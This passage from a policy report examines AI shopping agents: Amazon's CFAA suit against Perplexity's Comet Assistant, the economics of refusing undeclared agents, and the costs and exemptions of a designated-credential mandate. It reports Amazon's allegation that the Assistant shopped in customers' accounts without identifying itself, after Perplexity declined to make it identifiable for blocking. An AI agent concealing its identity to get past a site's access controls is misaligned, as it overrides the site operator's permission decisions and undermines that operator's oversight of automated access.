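### Amazon v. Perplexity

A shop could also forbid undeclared agents and sue the companies that provide them. Amazon, whose terms of service require agents to identify themselves, sued Perplexity over the Assistant, an agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. Amazon alleged that the Assistant had shopped in customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*.

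According to Ropes & Gray, another law firm, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the Amazon store. The firm says Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

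Both laws concern unauthorised access to computers. On March 9, 2026, a federal district court in California granted a preliminary injunction barring the Assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued. The court found that Amazon would probably win because Amazon hadn't authorised Perplexity's access, whether or not the customers had. If that reasoning had stood, a shop could have used anti-hacking law to keep out any agent it didn't want, even one sent by the account holder.

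The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, overturned the injunction on August 4. Its decision depended on how the Assistant works. When a customer asks it to find a kettle on Amazon, it takes screenshots of her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which analyse them and send back instructions on where to click. The customer's browser then sends the requests to Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

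The court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the court took to mean a person or company. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's view that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The California law defines access more broadly, but it also focuses on the person who gains or causes access, so the court reached the same result.

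Amazon's best precedent was Facebook's win against Power Ventures, whose own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook's site. The judges said that case was different because Perplexity's systems hadn't communicated with Amazon's. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminally liable for using an AI browser. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, among other things, that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price. In September the court refused to reconsider its decision.

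This ruling on the injunction was not a final judgment, and the case went back to the district court. The judges limited its scope, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." At least three important questions are still open.

One question is whether Amazon could win a claim for breach of contract. A footnote in the opinion preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service, and Ropes & Gray points to an earlier case that is encouraging for websites. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that hiQ Labs' collection of public data from LinkedIn wasn't unauthorised access under the CFAA. But a district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction.

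Amazon's terms bind its customers most directly. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in a comment on McCarthy's post what the ruling means for Perplexity's users if the law treats them as the ones accessing the site. Amazon might have a claim against them, but it would probably prefer to close an account or cancel an order, since few retailers want to sue customers over their purchases.

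It is also unclear how well technical blocking will work. The ruling doesn't require Amazon to admit anyone, so Amazon can still use detectors, CAPTCHAs and rate limits. Ropes & Gray suggests that businesses strengthen such measures along with their terms. Amazon already blocks Muse, but the Assistant is harder to block if it doesn't identify itself, which is presumably why Amazon wanted the user-agent string.

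The court also left open how the law applies to agents that act more autonomously or connect more directly to the website. Cooley warns that agents that don't use the customer's computer as a relay carry more legal risk. Muse is one of these agents, because its browser runs on Meta's computers, which contact the shop directly. A shop might therefore have a stronger case against Meta than Amazon had against Perplexity.

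Cloud agents are thus easier to detect and more exposed to anti-hacking claims. Shops have the most trouble with agents that run in the customer's own browser, because they are hard to tell apart from the customer and, after this ruling, anti-hacking law probably doesn't cover them.

### What a shop gains or loses by refusing

Many shops may not want to refuse undeclared agents, even when they can detect them. Suppose a shop makes 10% profit on each order. At Forter's average of $218 per order, 100 agent orders would earn it $2,180 in profit. If customers disputed 6 of them, as in Chargeflow's hypothetical example, and the shop lost every dispute, it would refund $1,308 and still be $872 ahead.

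On these figures, a shop gains from refusing agents only if customers dispute more than 10% of orders. The threshold is somewhat lower once the shop counts dispute fees and the risk of penalties from the card networks. Some customers would come back and buy the item themselves, which reduces the cost of refusal. But an agent comparing prices can move to another shop in seconds, and its user may never learn that the first shop refused it.

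Shops lose more to fraud on goods that are easy to resell, such as gift cards and concert tickets. A shop could reasonably require a signed request and a designated credential for those goods while letting any agent buy a kettle. Shops with thin margins also have more reason to be strict, because one lost dispute wipes out the profit from many orders.

Amazon's policy is a poor guide to what a small kettle shop would do. Customers come to Amazon directly, so it risks fewer sales by turning agents away. A large platform can also lose advertising revenue when software does the browsing, and Amazon can afford lawyers and its own detection systems.

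Small shops will mostly accept whatever their website or security company chooses. Cloudflare alone served 22.7% of websites in May 2026, according to figures that Fayolle and colleagues cite. If it changed its default treatment of undeclared agents, it would affect more shops than policies set by individual shops would. Few sites do much active blocking at present. Kang and colleagues cite research that found it on only 2% of the 10,000 most popular websites, though that research mainly concerned programs that collect web pages for AI companies.

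### What a legal duty to refuse would change

A law requiring every merchant to refuse undeclared agents would remove one reason for hesitation, the risk of losing those agents' orders to competitors that accept them. Providers would then have a strong reason to sign their agents' requests, because an agent that no shop accepted would be of little use.

But fines would also push shops towards stricter detectors. Suppose the shop in the 1% column changed its settings to catch 99% of undeclared agents and therefore wrongly flagged 5% of people. It would catch 900 more agents but turn away 39,600 more people, which no sensible shop would accept without a fine.

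The law could require merchants to refuse an ordinary card from an agent only when they know the buyer is an agent. In practice, a merchant would know this mainly because the agent had signed its requests to identify itself. The merchant would then have to refuse a signed agent's card but would accept the same card from an unsigned one, which would give honest providers a reason to stop signing. To avoid this, a legislature would have to require providers to sign and use the merchants' duty as a check on whether they did.

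A shop that recognises an agent may still not know whether the agent is paying with a designated token, since the token can look like any other card number at a guest checkout. The card network can recognise its own token but can't see how the browser behaved. A better rule might require a shop to add a warning to the authorisation request when it suspects automation. The issuer could then let designated tokens through and ask the cardholder to approve anything else. A person flagged by mistake would spend a few seconds approving the purchase instead of having it refused. Card networks would have to agree on a format for the warning, and issuers would have to act on it.

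Like 3-D Secure, this would do little to stop a fraudster who pays with their own card. Shops also find it hardest to recognise agents that people run at home from open weights, and the operators of those agents can ignore any rule about signing. For these agents, a duty on merchants would add little to the checks that issuers already make, even though the attraction of the duty was that it could cover them.

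## What a mandate would cost legitimate users

Most people who would have to comply with a designation mandate are honest shoppers whose agents have done nothing wrong. Ana might only have to spend a few minutes enrolling her card. Others could lose the ability to shop with an agent at all, including some who need one more than she does.

### People without an eligible card or device

A Visa agent token requires an eligible card and a passkey. A user could still buy a kettle herself, but a mandate would stop her from having an agent buy it if her bank hasn't joined the service, the service isn't available in her country, or she has no suitable device.

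Europe's strong customer authentication rule gives some idea of how many people a deadline can leave out. The EBA's *Report on the data provided by payment service providers on their readiness* found that in the median country, 91% of payment cards could support the check at the end of December 2020, when the requirement took full effect for cards. Four months later the figure had risen to 98%, but banks had already had years to prepare.

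Prepaid cards could let people without bank accounts use AI agents to make payments under a mandate. If issuers excluded anonymous cards, though, a fair mandate would need to ensure that these people could get prepaid cards with an identity check.

A mandate would also need to cover more than cards. Ravelin's *Global Payments Report 2026* (2026), from a company that sells fraud prevention, found that direct bank payments had become one of the three most popular ways to pay online in two of the EU countries it examined. If only card networks offered designated credentials, shoppers who pay that way would have to change how they pay to use an agent.

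### Disabled people who shop with software

For someone who can't use a mouse or read a checkout page, an agent may be the easiest way to shop without another person's help. But assistive software such as voice control can change the behaviour that detectors use to recognise a person, so an error rate measured on 56 students is a poor guide to how often a shop would refuse a blind customer.

An agent could avoid this by declaring itself as an assistive tool, but that would tell every shop that its user is disabled. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that where a user could have visited a site anonymously, her agent should by default be able to show that somebody has authorised it without saying who. An agent could similarly show that it qualifies for an exemption without giving the reason.

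Enrolment can be a barrier too. The European Commission acknowledged in its *Review of Directive 2015/2366/EU* (2023) that strong authentication had made it harder for many people to pay electronically. Almost four years after the authentication rule first applied, it therefore proposed requiring payment firms to offer methods that work for disabled and older customers and for people without smartphones. A designation mandate should include that duty from the start.

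### Privacy and prices

If every agent purchase left a record of the user's instruction, as purchases through Visa's system do, the networks would know a lot about what people wanted as well as where they spent their money. This information helps settle disputes, but it would also be valuable to advertisers. A mandate should limit how long companies can keep it and what else they can do with it.

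Designated credentials would also let a shop identify agents and treat them differently. It isn't clear whether agents would pay more or less. A shop might offer its lowest price to an agent that is comparing 20 sellers, or it might charge $2 more for a kettle because the agent won't look at adverts or buy anything on impulse. It could also withhold a discount code or shorten the returns period.

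The European Commission says that a ban on surcharges, which are extra fees for paying in a particular way, already applies to 95% of payments in the EU. This should stop most shops from adding a fee because Ana's agent paid with a card token, but it probably wouldn't stop a shop from showing the agent a higher price for the kettle.

Pattison and colleagues want platforms to disclose how they treat agents. Ana's provider could then warn her about shops that offer agents worse terms. An undeclared agent now avoids much of this worse treatment by looking like an ordinary customer, but it would lose that protection under a mandate.

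### Small developers and people who run their own agents

Visa says independent developers can use its system, but those who connect directly must go through the same registration and staged testing as a large provider. Visa must approve the developer as a participant and issue a business identifier. The developer must also join Visa's token service, its passkey service and the Trusted Agent Protocol, meet Visa's compliance and security requirements, and pass through two test environments before handling live payments. Connecting to the first environment alone takes about 10 business days.

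These requirements are reasonable for a company that will handle other people's money, but they are a lot to ask of a student who has written a shopping agent for a few friends, especially if Mastercard and other networks each have their own procedures.

Joining through an enabler is easier, but someone running OpenClaw at home may lack both the business number and the relationship with a merchant's bank that Visa asks for. Under a mandate, they would have to switch to an approved provider's agent or stop buying things through an agent, unless the law recognised something like the user-signed credential that Clifford Chance describes.

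A mandate would also mean less competition for everyone else. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, warn that a certification scheme can become a barrier to entry if its standards are too strict, and that established companies may capture it. They add that a platform knows its own systems best but may use safety rules to keep out rivals, while a government certifier may be too slow. They favour independent auditors under public oversight where refusal could shut out competitors.

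Card networks would face a similar conflict of interest. Companies now need Visa's approval to join a commercial programme, but under a mandate they could, in effect, need it to offer a shopping agent at all.

### A right to act through an agent

Zhang and Xu argue for a limited right to use an agent. A user should be able to authorise software to do anything they can do in their own account, and must be able to withdraw that permission. The agent must act in the user's name and stay within what the account allows. The right covers only how the user operates the account, so it gives them no new access to the platform's data or systems.

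Their economic argument concerns investment. Suppose a developer could spend $100,000 making an agent work well with one large shop and expects it to bring in $150,000. Once the developer has spent the money, the shop can demand half the revenue and threaten to block the agent if the developer refuses. The developer would then receive $75,000, a loss of $25,000. A developer who expects this won't build the agent, even though it would have been worth more than it cost. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

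But if users have full control, their agents can harm other people by overloading servers, exposing other customers' data or making fraud harder to detect, and the agents' developers don't bear all of that harm. Zhang and Xu therefore propose certified delegation, under which a platform may refuse agents that don't meet a published standard but may not refuse one that does merely because it is automated.

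The simulation of the three arrangements uses parameter values chosen for illustration, so its results don't estimate any real market. Investment is measured in the model's own units, in which the ideal level is 1.89.

| Who controls access | Agent provider's investment | Welfare lost compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| The platform | 1.01 | 19.5% |
| The user | 1.08 | 17.5% |
| The user, if the agent is certified | 1.96 | 9.5% |

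Certification did best in 13 of 14 versions of the model, but in the main version it beat both alternatives only when the standard fell in a band covering about 17% of the range Zhang and Xu examined. A much stricter or looser standard did worse than one of the simpler arrangements. Even the best standard required more investment than providers would choose to make, so they might need subsidies or lower fees.

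Pattison and colleagues make a moral argument for a similar position. They argue that an agent acting for Ana claims no right of its own, so a website has no more reason to refuse it than to refuse her browser. The Ninth Circuit came close to this view when it held that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling as a win for user control, though Amazon may still try to block agents.

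Platforms have a reasonable case for keeping control. They pay for the servers, fraud detection and identity systems that agents use. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one user's question can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. Many also rely on advertising that agents don't look at. A platform that can't refuse agents might spend less on improving its service. In Zhang and Xu's simulation, the platform's investment rises slightly under certified delegation, but this is only weakly reassuring because they chose the parameters.

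These arguments don't rule out a designation mandate. Zhang and Xu accept stricter standards for agents that make payments and would require extra confirmation for irreversible transfers. But in exchange, their proposal guarantees access to providers that meet the standard. A mandate alone would impose the burden of compliance and still let shops refuse the agent.

Pattison and colleagues would also ask whether a restriction serves its purpose, whether a milder one would work, and whether the benefits justify the burden. A mandate serves its purpose against faulty agents. It is harder to show that nothing milder would work, because better liability rules might achieve much of the same containment without banning ordinary cards.

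### What mandatory authentication cost in Europe

Europe's authentication rule is the closest large-scale comparison, because it also added a step to payments that were mostly legitimate. Before it took effect, research commissioned by Stripe forecast a €57 billion loss in European economic activity in the rule's first 12 months (Stripe, *SCA study forecasts €57 billion loss in economic activity in Europe*).

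Early failure rates were high. In Mastercard's data for the first half of 2021, about 22% of browser card payments and up to 53% of in-app ones failed at the extra authentication step, according to EMA (2022), a trade body for electronic-money firms. The payments consultancy CMSPI estimated an average European failure rate of 26% that August. Over a year, that rate would have put more than €82 billion of sales at risk, as Rolfe reports in *EU failure average of 26% leads to e-commerce losses of €82 billion*.

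The checks work better now, but they still fail often. In Ravelin's data for January to July 2025, 83% of European payments sent for 3-D Secure authentication passed. The pass rate was 75% when the issuer asked the customer to do something, such as enter a code. The overall pass rate ranged from 91% in the United Kingdom to 55% in Denmark and Greece.

Most of these failures probably didn't lose anyone a sale. Some of the people who failed were fraudsters, and many honest customers will have tried again or paid another way. Shops were also refusing good customers before the rule. The Paypers' *CMSPI releases SCA economic impact assessment* puts the online sales lost to such refusals at more than €20 billion a year, not counting the effect of mandatory authentication.

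Forter's *EMEA Research Report* (2026) is a better guide to lost sales. One clothing retailer raised the share of its payments exempt from strong authentication from 2.5% to 93%, and completed purchases rose by 1.7%. If failed checks usually meant lost sales, the increase should have been much larger. This is one retailer, described by a company that sells this kind of service, but it suggests a loss of a few per cent of purchases rather than a quarter.

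If a designation mandate had the same effect on a million agent orders averaging $218, about 17,000 orders worth $3.7 million would fail. The loss to shoppers would be much smaller, since many would buy the same thing themselves.

The European Commission estimated that the check had a one-off cost of over €5 billion and reduced fraud by almost €1 billion a year. On these figures, the rule takes more than five years to pay for itself, before counting lost sales or the fraud that moved elsewhere. A designation mandate could cost less because networks have already built much of the system, but it would also save less while agents make under 1% of purchases.

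### When a network cuts off a popular provider

Revoking agents' payment tokens in an emergency would also harm legitimate users. Suppose a provider's agents make a million purchases a week and a network revokes all of their tokens for three days. This would interrupt about 430,000 purchases, nearly all of them legitimate. Most users could wait or make the purchase themselves, but someone who relies on the agent might go without medicine or miss a train.

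An outage in France shows that a failure in one required step can stop honest payments. Payplug's *Dysfonctionnements en cours concernant l'authentification 3-D Secure* describes a fault that kept cardholders from paying from 5:00 to 13:30 on February 21. The failures came from one banking network. An automatic alert went off at 6:23, but the error rate was too low to summon the on-call staff. The investigation began only at 8:32, whereas a deliberate revocation would at least have someone in charge of it from the start.

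Without a mandate, a user whose agent lost its tokens could let it pay with her ordinary card until the network restored them. Harmful agents could use the same fallback. A mandate would remove it, but would also make each revocation more disruptive, so networks might wait longer before cutting off a provider.

Europe had a related problem with open banking. Banks generally had to maintain a backup connection in case the main one failed, and many payment firms kept using the backup because the main connection worked badly. In 2023 the European Commission proposed replacing the permanent backup with temporary access during breakdowns, provided that banks improved their main connections.

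A mandate could similarly let agents use ordinary cards for a limited time during a mass revocation, if the user confirmed each purchase with her issuer. Most honest users could then keep shopping and refuse a faulty agent's orders. Zhang and Xu also propose time limits on emergency suspensions, with recorded reasons and a right to appeal. These safeguards would help providers that a network had cut off by mistake.

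### What users would gain

In return, users would get spending limits, protection for their real card numbers, and a way to stop an agent without replacing the card. Stolen card numbers accounted for 72% of the value of fraud on French cards in 2025, according to the *Rapport annuel de l'Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement 2025* (2026) from OSMP, the French payments watchdog. Tokens address this kind of fraud directly, but thieves mostly get the numbers through fake emails and texts, and Ana could still fall for one of those.

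The average saving is small. Fraud accounted for 0.124% of online spending on French cards, so someone who spent €2,000 a year through an agent would face an expected loss of about €2.50, and her bank would usually refund any fraud. She may value avoiding the trouble of replacing a card and updating every subscription more than the money.

Careful enrolment also seems to reduce fraud. The fraud rate on French mobile payments fell by 43% in 2025, which OSMP attributes to banks consistently checking the cardholder's identity when she adds a card to her phone. Visa's agent tokens require a similar check.

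But Ana can get all of these benefits without a mandate by choosing a designated credential. A mandate would extend them to people who wouldn't have chosen one, including some who don't know about the option and others who have good reasons to refuse. It might also persuade more shops to support agent tokens, making the tokens more useful to everyone who has one.

### Exemptions

Exemptions could remove much of the burden, but each one would also give some harmful agents a way to keep paying with ordinary cards.

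| Exemption | Burden it removes | Gap it opens | What would narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small amounts | Enrolment for people who want an agent only for minor purchases | Many small orders can add up to a large one | A limit on the total as well as on each order |
| Purchases a person confirms | Enrolment for users who already approve every order | Users approve by reflex, and criminals approve their own orders | Confirmation through the issuer, not only in the agent's app |
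| Assistive use | Enrolment and refusals for people with few other ways to shop | Anyone could claim to qualify | A spending cap, with the issuer granting the exemption |

Europe already exempts some small online card payments from two-factor authentication. Fedorova explains in *SCA rules threaten existing PSP-merchant relationships* that payments above €30 may need it, depending on the fraud rates of the banks involved. A similar threshold for agents would leave most of their spending subject to the mandate, since their average order is far larger. However, a faulty agent could spend $1,160 on 40 orders of $29 without any order exceeding the threshold. An issuer could limit an agent's total spending only if it knew which payments came from agents.

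The exemption for confirmed purchases would cover far more, including most of what people buy through Muse and ChatGPT Wallet today. If providers later stopped asking users to approve purchases, the mandate would apply to their agents just as the risk increased.

The case for an exemption is strongest for assistive use, but this is also the hardest use to verify. Asking for medical evidence would be intrusive and would deter some of the people the exemption was meant to help. An issuer could instead grant the exemption to any customer who asked, up to a monthly limit, and tell shops only that the payment was exempt. Some people would claim the exemption without needing it, but the limit would restrict the harm this caused.

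French data suggest that payments exempt from strong authentication should still go through 3-D Secure, the normal checking system. In 2025, the fraud rate on domestic online payments was 0.03% for those that went through 3-D Secure without strong authentication, 0.06% for those with strong authentication, and 0.13% for those that used neither. Part of the difference arises because issuers exempt the safest payments, but they can do that only when they receive a request and can refuse it.

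Exemptions also need regular review. French banks have been restricting card payments by post and telephone, which don't go through the online check. Spending through those channels fell by 21% in 2025 but fraud fell by only 7%, so the fraud rate rose from 0.271% to 0.322%. If honest users moved to designated credentials and left an exemption mostly to people avoiding those credentials, the fraud rate on exempt agent payments could rise in the same way.

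A mandate could follow the French example and let an exempt agent use an ordinary card if it told the issuer that an agent was paying. Ana could then send her agent to buy a $20 kettle descaler without enrolling her card, and her issuer could still refuse the payment in an emergency.
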